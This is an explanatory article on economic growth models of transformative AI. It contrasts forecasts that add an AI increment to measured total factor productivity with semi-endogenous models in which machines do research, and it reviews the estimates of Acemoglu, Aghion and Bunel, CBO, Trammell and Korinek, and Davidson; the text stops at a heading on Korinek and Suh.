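# Semi-endogenous growth models of transformative AI and forecasts based on the productivity residual

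## How do forecasts based on the productivity residual estimate AI's effect?

Economists have two main methods for estimating how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic growth. In the first, forecasters estimate how much AI will raise the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined capital and labour, and add that increase to an existing projection. In the second, they use an idea production function, an equation for how research effort turns into new ideas, to work out how growth changes once machines do some or all of the research. Semi-endogenous growth models use the second method. In these models, growth comes from research, but ideas get harder to find, so sustaining growth requires ever more researchers.

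Most forecasts that add an increment to total factor productivity (TFP) put AI's contribution between about 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, while models of research can produce growth of more than 30% a year under some assumptions. The choice of method therefore greatly affects estimates of the impact of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

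### Growth accounting

TFP comes from growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into the part that more capital and labour explain and the part they don't:

$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $g_A$ is the growth rate of TFP. The weight $1-\alpha$ is the labour share, the fraction of national income that workers receive. The rest, $\alpha$, goes to the owners of capital. Income shares are the weights because in a competitive market each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. If workers receive 60% of income, 1% more labour should raise output by about 0.6%.

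Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, with a labour share of 60%. Capital explains 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points of the growth and labour explains 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. The remaining 0.8 points are TFP growth.

Statisticians get the 0.8 by measuring everything else and subtracting, which is why economists call TFP a residual. The residual reflects new technology (in Jones and Tonetti's accounting of the past, largely the shift of tasks to fast-improving machines), but also better management, errors in measuring capital, and changes in how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. Statisticians can adjust for some of this, though the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) calls the adjustments imperfect.

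Recent American data show how much the adjustments can matter. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% over the four quarters to early 2026, and some observers credited AI. But in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (July 2026), Philip Luck of the Washington think tank CSIS points to a TFP measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that strips out changes in utilisation. That measure grew by 0.07%. One year of a noisy series is weak evidence, but Luck also finds that the industries most exposed to AI were not the ones where productivity accelerated through 2024. The industries that cut hours most were those that had kept too many workers during the pandemic. Federal Reserve staff also judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). Forecasters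 therefore can't estimate AI's contribution just by extrapolating the residual, and in practice they draw on studies of individual tasks.

A forecast also needs an assumption about how the income shares behave as the economy changes. The usual one is Cobb-Douglas production:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

With this function, the shares stay at $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ however much capital accumulates, because Cobb-Douglas has an elasticity of substitution, σ, equal to one. The elasticity measures how easily one input or task replaces another, as the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is one and machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use 1% more machines per worker and spend the same proportions on each as before. Spending shifts away from the input that becomes cheaper if σ is below one (gross complements)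 and towards it if σ is above one (gross substitutes).

In a residual-based forecast, $A$ is exogenous, meaning that output and capital in the model don't affect it. But capital does respond to $A$. When TFP rises, output rises, people invest part of the extra income, and the larger capital stock raises output again. This is why estimates for labour productivity (output per hour) are higher than estimates for TFP, and why comparing forecasts requires checking which of the two each number refers to. *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), estimates that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and, in the same scenarios, 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth.

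### Hulten's theorem

Forecasters estimate how cost savings on single tasks affect the whole economy using a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes, when AI lowers the cost of a task, aggregate TFP rises by the percentage cost saving times the task's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 5% of GDP and AI makes it 20% cheaper, TFP rises by 1%.

The calculation uses nothing else about the economy because, in an efficient economy, each worker and machine already produces about as much value where it is as it would in its next best use. Moving a few of them to other uses after the improvement adds almost nothing, so the direct saving is nearly the whole gain.

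The theorem requires markets competitive enough for prices to reflect costs, and a change small enough to leave the task's share of GDP roughly where it was. When the change is large, the gain can depend heavily on σ. If the cost of a task with 5% of GDP falls by 25%, the theorem's rule of thumb gives a gain of 1.25%. An exact calculation gives 1.3% if the economy uses all tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), 1.4% if σ is one and 1.7% if σ is two, so the rule is close enough for most purposes. If the cost falls by 90%, the rule gives 4.5%, while the exact gains for the same three values of σ are 4.7%, 12% and 45%.

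### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to a decade of AI. The paper circulated from 2024, and most later estimates either borrow its formula or answer it. One answer, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, lays out the four inputs:

1. Tasks that AI could affect account for 19.9% of GDP. The figure rests on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of what language models can do.
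2. Firms will find AI worth adopting in 23% of those tasks. This comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, at the costs of the time. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of GDP.
3. In those tasks AI saves 27% of labour costs. That is the average of two experiments, one in which professionals wrote 40% faster with ChatGPT and one in which customer-service agents with an AI assistant handled 14% more.
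4. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so a 27% saving on labour is a saving of about 15% overall.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives about 0.7%. Acemoglu's published version has a slightly lower ceiling of 0.66% more TFP after ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu argues that even this is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and where success is easy to recognise. Many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success that an AI system can learn from. Allowing for these tasks lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%.

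Acemoglu acknowledges that AI could change how scientists make discoveries, but he leaves this out because he thinks large advances of that sort are unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. That is a judgement about timing, which the formula neither supports nor tests. The theorem applies so long as AI works by making existing tasks cheaper, and the formula counts only the cost savings. Suppose research makes up 3% of GDP and AI makes it 25% cheaper. The formula gives a one-time gain of 0.75%, the same as for an equal saving on bookkeeping. It omits the further gains if laboratories spend the saving on more research, which would produce extra ideas that raise $A$ for every industry, year after year.

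### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula but change three of its inputs. They set exposure at 60%, the profitable share at 50% and the labour cost saving at 40%, and keep the labour share at 0.57. Multiplying the four inputs gives a productivity gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, compared with Acemoglu's 0.07. The higher exposure multiplies the result by 3.0, the higher profitable share by 2.2 and the larger saving by 1.5.

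Their case is strongest on profitability. Holding the share of exposed tasks where adoption is profitable at 23% for a decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper in that time. Svanberg and colleagues also modelled falling costs. They estimated that adoption would be profitable in about half of the exposed tasks within ten years if computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, and in about 80% if costs halve every year.

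The exposure figure looks weaker. It comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that rates the abilities jobs require, whereas Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks. The figure is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume the share of GDP is similar. They then apply savings measured in writing, programming and customer service to all the exposed work, though there is little reason to expect the same savings across such a wide range of work.

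The dispute over the size of the cost saving is about whether to include an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster with an AI coding tool. Acemoglu left it out because the task was so narrow. Including it, and using the later figure of 25% for the customer-service gain, gives an average gain of 40%. Treating this as a 40% cost saving is a small error, because someone who produces 40% more per hour costs 29% less per unit of output. However, the estimate may be too low because all three experiments used AI systems several generations older than those of 2026.

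Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year to productivity growth, across the parameter values they consider defensible. They also make cruder estimates by analogy. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched the wave of electrification in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 if it matched the American computer and internet boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Neither approach covers the automation of research. They note this in the abstract and suggest that their estimate of 0.68 may therefore be a lower bound, though they add that weak competition among AI suppliers could reduce the effect.

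### Official and institutional projections

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, also starts from Acemoglu's formula. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, uses the same task ratings as Acemoglu but finds 40% of GDP exposed to AI, where Acemoglu found 20%. Most of the difference comes from how they treat one category of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues, who produced the ratings, sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do and gave the middle category a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took that score to mean 50% of the work and excluded the category. Arnon includes it with a weight of 70%, because Eloundou and colleagues defined it as tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work.

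Arnon also adds an adoption timeline, which the original formula lacks, based on how earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud services spread. In the resulting forecast, AI's contribution to TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new tasks to apply it to.

| Estimate | Share of GDP exposed | Share of that worth automating | Labour cost saving | Gain in TFP |
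|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | at most 0.66% over ten years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising later | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | about 6.8% over ten years |

In Arnon's projection, TFP in 2075 is 3.7% higher than it would have been without AI, but its growth rate is almost back to its old trend. Growth remains just under 0.04 percentage points above that trend because the industries that gain most from AI were already growing faster. The analysis does not account for AI's effect on innovation, which Arnon says could be positive or negative.

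OECD economists estimate AI's effect industry by industry. They combine measured gains in particular tasks with each industry's exposure to AI and several adoption scenarios, then add up the effects in a model where industries buy from one another, so savings in one industry lower costs for its customers. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the United States, with gains up to 50% smaller in other G7 countries, where industries differ and adoption may be slower. Filippucci and colleagues also discuss innovation as a possible upside.

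The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, first built a small AI adjustment into its baseline in February 2026. The adjustment adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy, over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). As a result, output in 2036 is 1% higher than it would be without AI, according to the Fortune article *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026). CBO (2026) attributes the faster productivity growth to wider adoption of generative AI. Research has no separate role in CBO's growth model, because TFP, including the AI increment, enters as an input alongside labour and capital.

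Dynan and colleagues extend the exercise to thirty years. In their most dramatic scenario, AI permanently displaces many workers, yet TFP grows only one percentage point a year faster than CBO projects. They chose that number to illustrate the budget consequences and attach no probability to it. Their set-up has no mechanism that would increase the extra growth over time.

### Strengths of the method

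The method still has advantages over its rival. Most of its inputs have been measured or could be, such as wages by occupation, time saved in an experiment, and the share of firms using a tool. Its assumptions are also easy to find and change. Anyone who thinks 23% is too low can put in 50% and roughly double the result, and the dispute between Acemoglu and his critics has been productive largely because it is about three numbers. But different inputs can produce very different results. Haskel and Corrado, who call the approach "task accounting", cite forecasts for labour productivity growth that range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year.

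The simple formula is also a good approximation for cost savings of this size. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply a sizable saving, about 23% on 30% of GDP. The formula gives a gain of 6.8%, while the exact gain is 7.3% if σ is zero and 8.9% if σ is two. Costs would have to fall by something like 90% for the choice of σ to be decisive.

Forecasts based on the productivity residual are well suited to ten-year budget projections. New ideas usually take years to reach production, so most of AI's measurable effect over that period may well come from firms adopting existing tools. An overly optimistic forecast would also understate deficits. In CBO's sensitivity analysis, which CSIS cites, a lasting error of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes the cumulative federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. CBO has not published a figure for AI's contribution after the first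 decade.

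## What changes when machines can do the research?

The formula behind most residual-based forecasts treats research as one more task that AI makes cheaper. Growth theorists treat research separately because any number of people can use the same idea at once. To equip a million workers, a firm needs a million computers but only one spreadsheet program. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas.

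### The idea production function

Most work on AI and growth starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the literature that they revised in September 2025, write it roughly as follows:

$$Y \propto A\,L \qquad\qquad g_A \propto A^{-\beta} L^{\lambda}$$

The first equation makes output proportional to productivity times the number of workers. Capital doesn't appear because Trammell and Korinek assume that capital and labour are gross complements in production. As machines are added, there are soon too few people to work with them, so the supply of labour limits output. The second equation is the idea production function. $L$ can stand for researchers as well as workers as long as a constant share of people do research.

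The exponent λ measures how strongly the growth of $A$ responds to more research at a given time. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 3, each doubling of $A$ means that the next 1% improvement takes eight times as much research. (Papers that write φ for the exponent on $A$ mean 1 − β.)

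Growth is steady when the two terms on the right of the second equation offset each other. The term $A^{-\beta}$ shrinks at a rate of $\beta g_A$ and $L^{\lambda}$ grows at a rate of $\lambda g_L$, so

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda\, g_L}{\beta}$$

If the number of researchers stops growing, $g_A$ falls towards zero.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing American TFP growth by the effective number of researchers. In the working-paper version, research productivity fell by 5.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, so the economy had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Dividing that 5.3% by TFP growth of about 1.5% a year gives a β of a little over 3 if λ is one. Trammell and Korinek use λ/β ≈ 1/3, which means that 1% more research eventually raises $A$ by about a third of a percent.

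If the population grows by 1% a year, steady growth in $A$ is then only a third of a percent a year, far below the historical rate. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) explains the gap by attributing only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth. He attributes the rest to more schooling, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of the world's population in research. These gains can't continue forever, and once they level off, growth heads toward the steady rate.

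### Putting capital in the researchers' place

Now suppose that AI lets capital do the research while production still needs people. Capital grows in line with output, because people save part of their income, and output is proportional to $AL$. Replacing $L$ with $K$ in the idea production function gives

$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta}K^{\lambda} \propto A^{-\beta}(AL)^{\lambda} = A^{\lambda-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

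A higher $A$ still makes the next idea harder to find, but it also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can build more automated researchers. Steady growth becomes

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda\, g_L}{\beta-\lambda}$$

With λ/β = 1/3 and 1% population growth, automating research raises steady TFP growth by 50%, from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. This is still far below explosive growth, which in this literature usually means more than 30% a year.

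The gain is limited because each round of feedback is a third of the size of the one before. If research input rises by 1%, $A$ eventually rises by 1/3%. Output and capital rise by 1/3% too, which adds 1/3% to research input, and that raises $A$ by another 1/9%. The next round adds 1/27%, and the total rise in $A$ over all rounds is 1/2%.

If λ is greater than β, each round is larger than the last and growth is hyperbolic, so the model's output becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose λ − β = 1 and the population is constant. The growth rate is then proportional to $A$, and each doubling of $A$ takes half as long as the previous one. If the first takes ten years, the model reaches infinity in twenty. Real output can't do that, so the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. (A footnote to the paper's summary table sorts the cases by λ/(λ − β), which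 is undefined at the threshold. The derivation compares λ with β.)

The same condition explains a well-known result that seems to contradict this one. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows that fully automating research leads to infinite output in finite time even if production uses only labour. Its example sets λ to one and assumes that existing ideas make new ones easier to find in absolute terms (φ > 0), which puts β below one. The two results differ because of the value of β, and the economy-wide estimate from Bloom and colleagues, which is near 3, favours the less dramatic one.

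However, steady-state growth is a poor guide to the first few decades. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling roughly every ten months. If total research input rose tenfold, $A$ would eventually be 2.2 times as high with λ/β = 1/3, or 3.2 times as high including the feedback through capital. The boost to growth would also fade slowly. A formula that Jones derives implies that, with λ = 1 and 1% population growth, a one-time doubling of research effort would double the growth rate at first, and the rate would take about 40 years to fall halfway back.

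### When capital can also do more of the production

The feedback is stronger if extra capital can raise output without extra workers. Trammell and Korinek examine this with Cobb-Douglas production, full automation of research and a constant population:

$$Y \propto A K^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad g_A \propto A^{-\beta}K^{\lambda}$$

If capital stays proportional to output, then $K \propto A K^{\alpha}$, which rearranges to $K \propto A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Putting this into the idea production function gives

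$$g_A \propto A^{\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}-\beta}$$

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is positive:

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha} > \beta$$

With λ = 1 and β = 3, hyperbolic growth requires α to exceed two thirds. Capital's share of income is now about one third, which makes the left side 1.5, half the threshold. If the population grows by 1% a year, automating research at that capital share doubles steady TFP growth from 0.33% to 0.67% a year. Growth in income per person, which also benefits from the extra capital, rises from 0.5% to 1%.

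The condition can be rewritten as 1 − α < λ/β, so labour's share of income must be smaller than the returns to research. The threshold for α therefore depends on the estimate of λ/β. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that average researcher ability fell as the profession expanded, which made research look less productive than it was. Correcting for this raises λ/β to about 3/5 and lowers the threshold for α from 67% to 40%, not far above capital's present share. The corrected figure may be the better one for automated research, since AI developers can copy their best model any number of times.

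Trammell and Korinek give other reasons why the historical ratio might be too low. A laboratory can spend extra money on one larger AI system, whereas extra human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, so λ may be higher for machines. Ideas may also be hard to find partly because people can't consider large combinations of existing ideas, in which case β may be lower for machines. Returns to research on chips and software also look much higher than the economy-wide average. These are reasons to doubt that 1/3 applies to automated research, but only the figures for chips and software provide another value to use. However, if researchers need data from real factories, hospitals and customers, adding more virtual researchers will stop helping once they run short of data.

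### Why an AI increment can't be added to fixed TFP

In a residual-based forecast, the forecaster starts with a path for $A$, adds AI's contribution and then calculates capital and output. Once capital does research, the forecaster has to solve for all three together, because $A$ depends on capital, capital depends on output and output depends on $A$. Any figure for AI's contribution, such as 0.1 percentage points a year, already depends on assumptions about how much capital goes into research and how fast that capital grows.

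A projection of TFP without AI extends a trend that human researchers produced as their numbers rose and ideas became harder to find. If machines take over the research, that trend changes, so forecasters can't treat it as a fixed baseline and add AI's effect to it.

One-time gains also compound. Suppose a better AI model gives automated laboratories a one-time productivity gain of 1%. With λ/β = 1/3, this directly raises $A$ by 0.33%. Repeated feedback eventually brings the total increase to 0.5% if production depends on labour, or 0.67% if production is Cobb-Douglas with a capital share of one third. Above the threshold for hyperbolic growth, the effect has no upper limit.

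The feedback can shrink a gain as well as enlarge it. If something other than research lifts $A$ above its steady path, the remaining ideas are harder to find and growth runs below trend, as Trammell and Korinek noted in 2023. Taken literally, this means savings of the kind Acemoglu estimates would slowly fade. That seems doubtful for something like cheaper bookkeeping, which doesn't obviously make scientific discoveries harder. The example shows the weakness of using one number for all technology.

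Growth accounting remains valid as a record of the past, since the residual is the same whether people or machines did the research. But it can't show how much of the residual depended on earlier investment in automated research.

None of this implies explosive growth. With the economy-wide estimate of λ/β and production that depends on labour, ignoring the feedback misstates steady growth by 0.17 percentage points a year. That is larger than the 0.1 points that CBO adds for AI, so it matters for a budget projection, but it is too small to call transformative.

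### Automating production

Growth can also take off while $A$ remains exogenous. Suppose machines can do everything that workers do in production, including building more machines. Output is then roughly $AK$, where $A$ is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. A shortage of workers no longer limits the returns to capital, so output grows exponentially even if $A$ is constant. If $A$ also rises at a steady rate, growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of machines doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Labour's share of income falls towards zero.

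A common objection is that land, energy and minerals would run short. Trammell and Korinek test this by adding a resource in fixed supply, with Cobb-Douglas production and a constant resource share. If capital does all the other work, its share is one minus the resource share, and steady growth in output is

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{\text{resource share}}$$

Natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If machines replace workers in production and the resource share is 5%, output grows 20 times as fast as TFP. With a capital share of one third and a constant workforce, it grows only 1.5 times as fast. Automating production thus makes growth about 13 times faster. With TFP growth of 1% a year, output growth rises from 1.5% to 20%. If machines also do the research, α is 0.95, and λ/(1 − α) is 20 when λ is one. This is far above a β of 3, so growth is hyperbolic even though natural resources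 are fixed.

These results depend on the resource share staying at 5% while output multiplies. Trammell and Korinek point out that the share isn't rising appreciably, and that the Earth receives energy from sunlight more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses energy. But they cite estimates that other inputs replace energy poorly over short periods, and suggest that the share may have stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to use resources more efficiently. If resources and other inputs are gross complements, the resource share would rise as machines multiplied, and growth would eventually depend on further inventions that save resources. With λ below β, growth would then slow even if machines did all the work and all the research. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of acceleration first.

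The current version of the paper therefore puts more weight on automating production than on automating research. It treats much faster growth as a robust result of automating production, but its abstract says that automating research "may not produce it in isolation". The October 2023 abstract instead presented automated research as speeding growth further and judged that sufficiently advanced AI would probably deliver both effects. That version's conclusion stressed how many models allow ever-increasing growth rates. The algebra hardly changed between the versions. The 2023 paper already contained the condition that λ must exceed β, written in terms of φ, and cited the estimate from Bloom and colleagues that fails it.

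Automating research could still matter a great deal if it led to automated production sooner. Trammell and Korinek think this is likely, because machines that can do all production tasks are possible in principle and faster research would produce them sooner. The period in which research is automated but production is not may therefore be short.

### Rival theories of growth

All these results assume that growth has stayed roughly constant, despite the huge increase in research, because ideas get harder to find. Fully endogenous growth theories instead hold that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth, and that something else stops additional researchers from speeding it up.

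In many of these theories, a larger population supports more kinds of goods, and the extra researchers work on those, so the effort spent on improving each product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues seem to refute this by finding that research productivity also falls within individual products and firms. But Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, thinks the dispute is still open, because entrepreneurs may abandon products that become hard to improve for ones with more room for improvement.

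Trammell has a different objection. Almost all these models imply that an economy could produce unlimited output very quickly by concentrating its research on fewer and fewer products. Any country or large firm could have tried this, and Trammell finds it much more plausible that the models are wrong than that the world has missed an enormous opportunity.

The exception is a 1998 model by Alwyn Young, in which adding researchers to a given product soon stops helping. Trammell and Korinek simplify this by assuming that $g_A$ rises with research effort but can never exceed some maximum. Such a maximum might exist because experiments have to happen in sequence. Trammell's example is that no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Automating research would then only bring $g_A$ closer to its maximum. If machines also did all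 the production, output growth would still accelerate without limit, because the robots would copy themselves ever faster, but output would never become infinite at a finite date.

The estimate of λ/β can't rule out severe limits on parallel research, because very different values of λ and β can give the same ratio. For example, λ = 1 with β = 3 gives the same ratio as λ = 0.1 with β = 0.3. But a tenfold increase in research initially makes $A$ grow ten times as fast with the first pair, and only 26% faster with the second. We therefore can't learn much from data on long-run growth about how quickly automated research would raise $A$. The limits might also ease over time, since faster computers can shorten some experiments, but Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about how much.

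Creative destruction is a separate objection, based on incentives. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from its invention until a better one replaces it. If AI speeds up invention, each firm has less time to earn that profit, and beyond some point the research isn't worth paying for. Many models of creative destruction treat capital as the only input to research and still don't produce explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which automation slows growth because AI speeds up one of two stages of innovation, which shortens the monopoly that rewards investment in the other.

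This is a good reason to doubt that private firms would finance an explosion in research by themselves. It limits what the economy as a whole could do much less, because governments can fund research directly or subsidise it when patents no longer provide enough reward.

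## What did Davidson and Korinek and Suh conclude, and from which assumptions?

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10% but also considers stagnation highly plausible. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can. In their main AGI scenarios, output ends up growing by 18% a year while wages collapse. Davidson's central argument depends on machines doing research, but Korinek and Suh's 18% growth rate does not, because their main model contains no research.

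### Davidson's question

Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to know how much priority to give to risks from advanced AI. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated an 80% chance that, by 2100, AI would make gross world product (GWP), the world's total output, grow by 20–30% a year. At 30% a year, output would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30 years. Davidson asked whether economics gives good reason to dismiss Cotra's estimate.

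Most of the long-range projections Davidson reviewed can't show an acceleration from AI, because they treat technology as exogenous and assume it grows at a constant rate. In the most thorough expert survey he found, the average forecast for growth in world output per person was 2.1% a year up to 2100, and every expert thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. But the organisers had shown the experts only 20th-century data and hadn't mentioned AI.

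### Why growth once accelerated

Over a longer period, growth did accelerate. In the data Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He attributes this to labour, capital and technology all rising with output. More output fed more people and paid for more tools, and more people had more ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea, so doubling workers, tools and technology more than doubles output, and growth speeds up.

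Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output still paid for more capital, but it no longer led to more people. Capital and technology weren't enough to keep growth accelerating, and growth in income per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year.

AI could restore the link because an economy can use its output to build AI systems. If those systems can replace workers in both production and research, the total supply of labour, human and artificial, rises with output. Davidson finds that this feedback would then overcome the falling productivity of research. Even if natural resources account for 10% of income, the condition for hyperbolic growth holds, because its left side is 0.9/0.1 = 9, well above a β of 3.

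Davidson uses several models of long-run growth to test the objection that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the 20th century. With β anywhere between 0.5 and 3, growth accelerates when population responds to output and stays steady when it doesn't. This makes the demographic transition the likelier cause, but only if the models describe history correctly.

Growth may not have accelerated gradually over history. Most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, and the data before 1500 are so poor that growth could have been roughly constant for thousands of years. Davidson's best evidence for a gradual feedback between population and technology comes from a 1993 study by Michael Kremer of five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago. By 1500, their ranking by technology matched their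 ranking by initial population. But five regions are a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate. He still thinks the feedback probably played an important role. He adds that if growth jumped once for reasons we don't understand, we can't rule out another jump.

A model by Davidson's colleague David Roodman, fitted to 12,000 years of gross world product, has a median projection of explosive growth starting in 2043. Davidson objects to simply extrapolating the acceleration this way because the model assumes that output still leads to more people, and because it implies growth of about 7% in 2019. When he starts from actual recent growth and gives more weight to recent data, the median date moves to 2093.

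### Stagnation, and the probabilities

Without such AI, Davidson expects growth to slow. Over about 80 years, exponential growth in the number of researchers has produced only constant growth in income per person. Semi-endogenous models explain this well, and he assigns that explanation a probability of about 75%. The United Nations projects much slower population growth this century, so the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, which should reduce income growth.

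Davidson also looked for a theory in which growth stays at 2%. Most candidates work only if one parameter has an exact value, and the slightest deviation sends growth towards zero or infinity. So he thinks the steady growth of the past century could well be temporary.

His probabilities for growth in world output per person are:

| Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
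| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Average growth of 1.5% to 5% | about 25% |
| Average growth below 1.5% | about 40% |

The total is slightly above 100% because of rounding. Stagnation is the most likely of the four outcomes. In a shorter account in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) gives a probability of at least 25% that by 2100 the world economy will double only about every 50 years.

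Davidson's 30% probability of explosive growth is mostly the product of three probability estimates. He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job that a top worker could do remotely. He thinks it 80% likely that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and 75% likely that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. The product is 27%, and a small chance of explosive growth from some other cause adds about one percentage point. The "more than 10%" in his conclusion is a lower bound that he considers robust. He says his estimate might be 15% or 60% on another day.

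The 45% is the most dated of these numbers, since Davidson chose it more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Anyone who is sure that such AI will exist by 2080 can replace it with 100%, which gives a 60% chance of explosive growth. The 75% is the least well supported, because Davidson did very little research on bottlenecks.

### Benjamin Jones's objections

Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on automated research with Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report. He found it clear and balanced but thought 30% growth very unlikely. The two then exchanged replies.

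Davidson and Jones first disagreed about the historical precedent. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and so might rise tenfold again, to 30%. Jones replied that the ratio depends on the starting point, because the rise was a hundredfold from 0.03% and infinite from zero. The robust fact is that growth rose by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakens his argument, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%. That seems a fair reply to anyone who dismisses 30% out of hand, which is all Davidson claims for it.

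Jones also noted that 30% annual growth would raise incomes roughly a thousandfold in 25 years, while average American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson answered that technological progress before 1500 mostly increased the population and had little effect on income, and that ten years at 30% would bring about as much progress as a century at 3%. Jones partly accepted this, and found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it, which would multiply incomes by 250 billion.

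Another objection was that economies would have to replace their infrastructure very quickly, and that people whose skills or equipment lost their value would try to stop it. Davidson replied that some paths need little new infrastructure. If everyone consumed as much as people who spend $1 million a year, world income per person would be 100 times higher, and getting there in 18 years would mean growth of 30% a year. It looks doubtful that this path would need little new infrastructure, since large houses and frequent flights for everyone would take a great deal of construction. Jones argued that poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, which the AI growth models don't address. Davidson thought AI could at least make up for a shortage of skills. On political resistance, he argued that if one region allowed full automation,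 the others would have to follow or see that region come to dominate the world economy.

Jones put most weight on bottlenecks. Agriculture fell from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent because farms became more productive and food became cheap. Computing power has grown by more than 30% a year without speeding up economic growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't shorten anyone's journey. Research would also face delays, because even a brilliant AI system couldn't test some theories until a bigger particle collider was built.

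Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold rise, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two thirds. In the standard formula, if people and machines stay in their current tasks, output rises by a factor of

$$0.5^{\,\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

This gives a fourfold rise when σ is 2/3, while Jones's 50% requires a σ of about 0.37. Even a fourfold rise allows only about five years of 30% growth. For growth to continue at that rate, AI would have to take over more tasks, and Davidson suggests that AI systems could do the research needed for that.

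### Korinek and Suh's model

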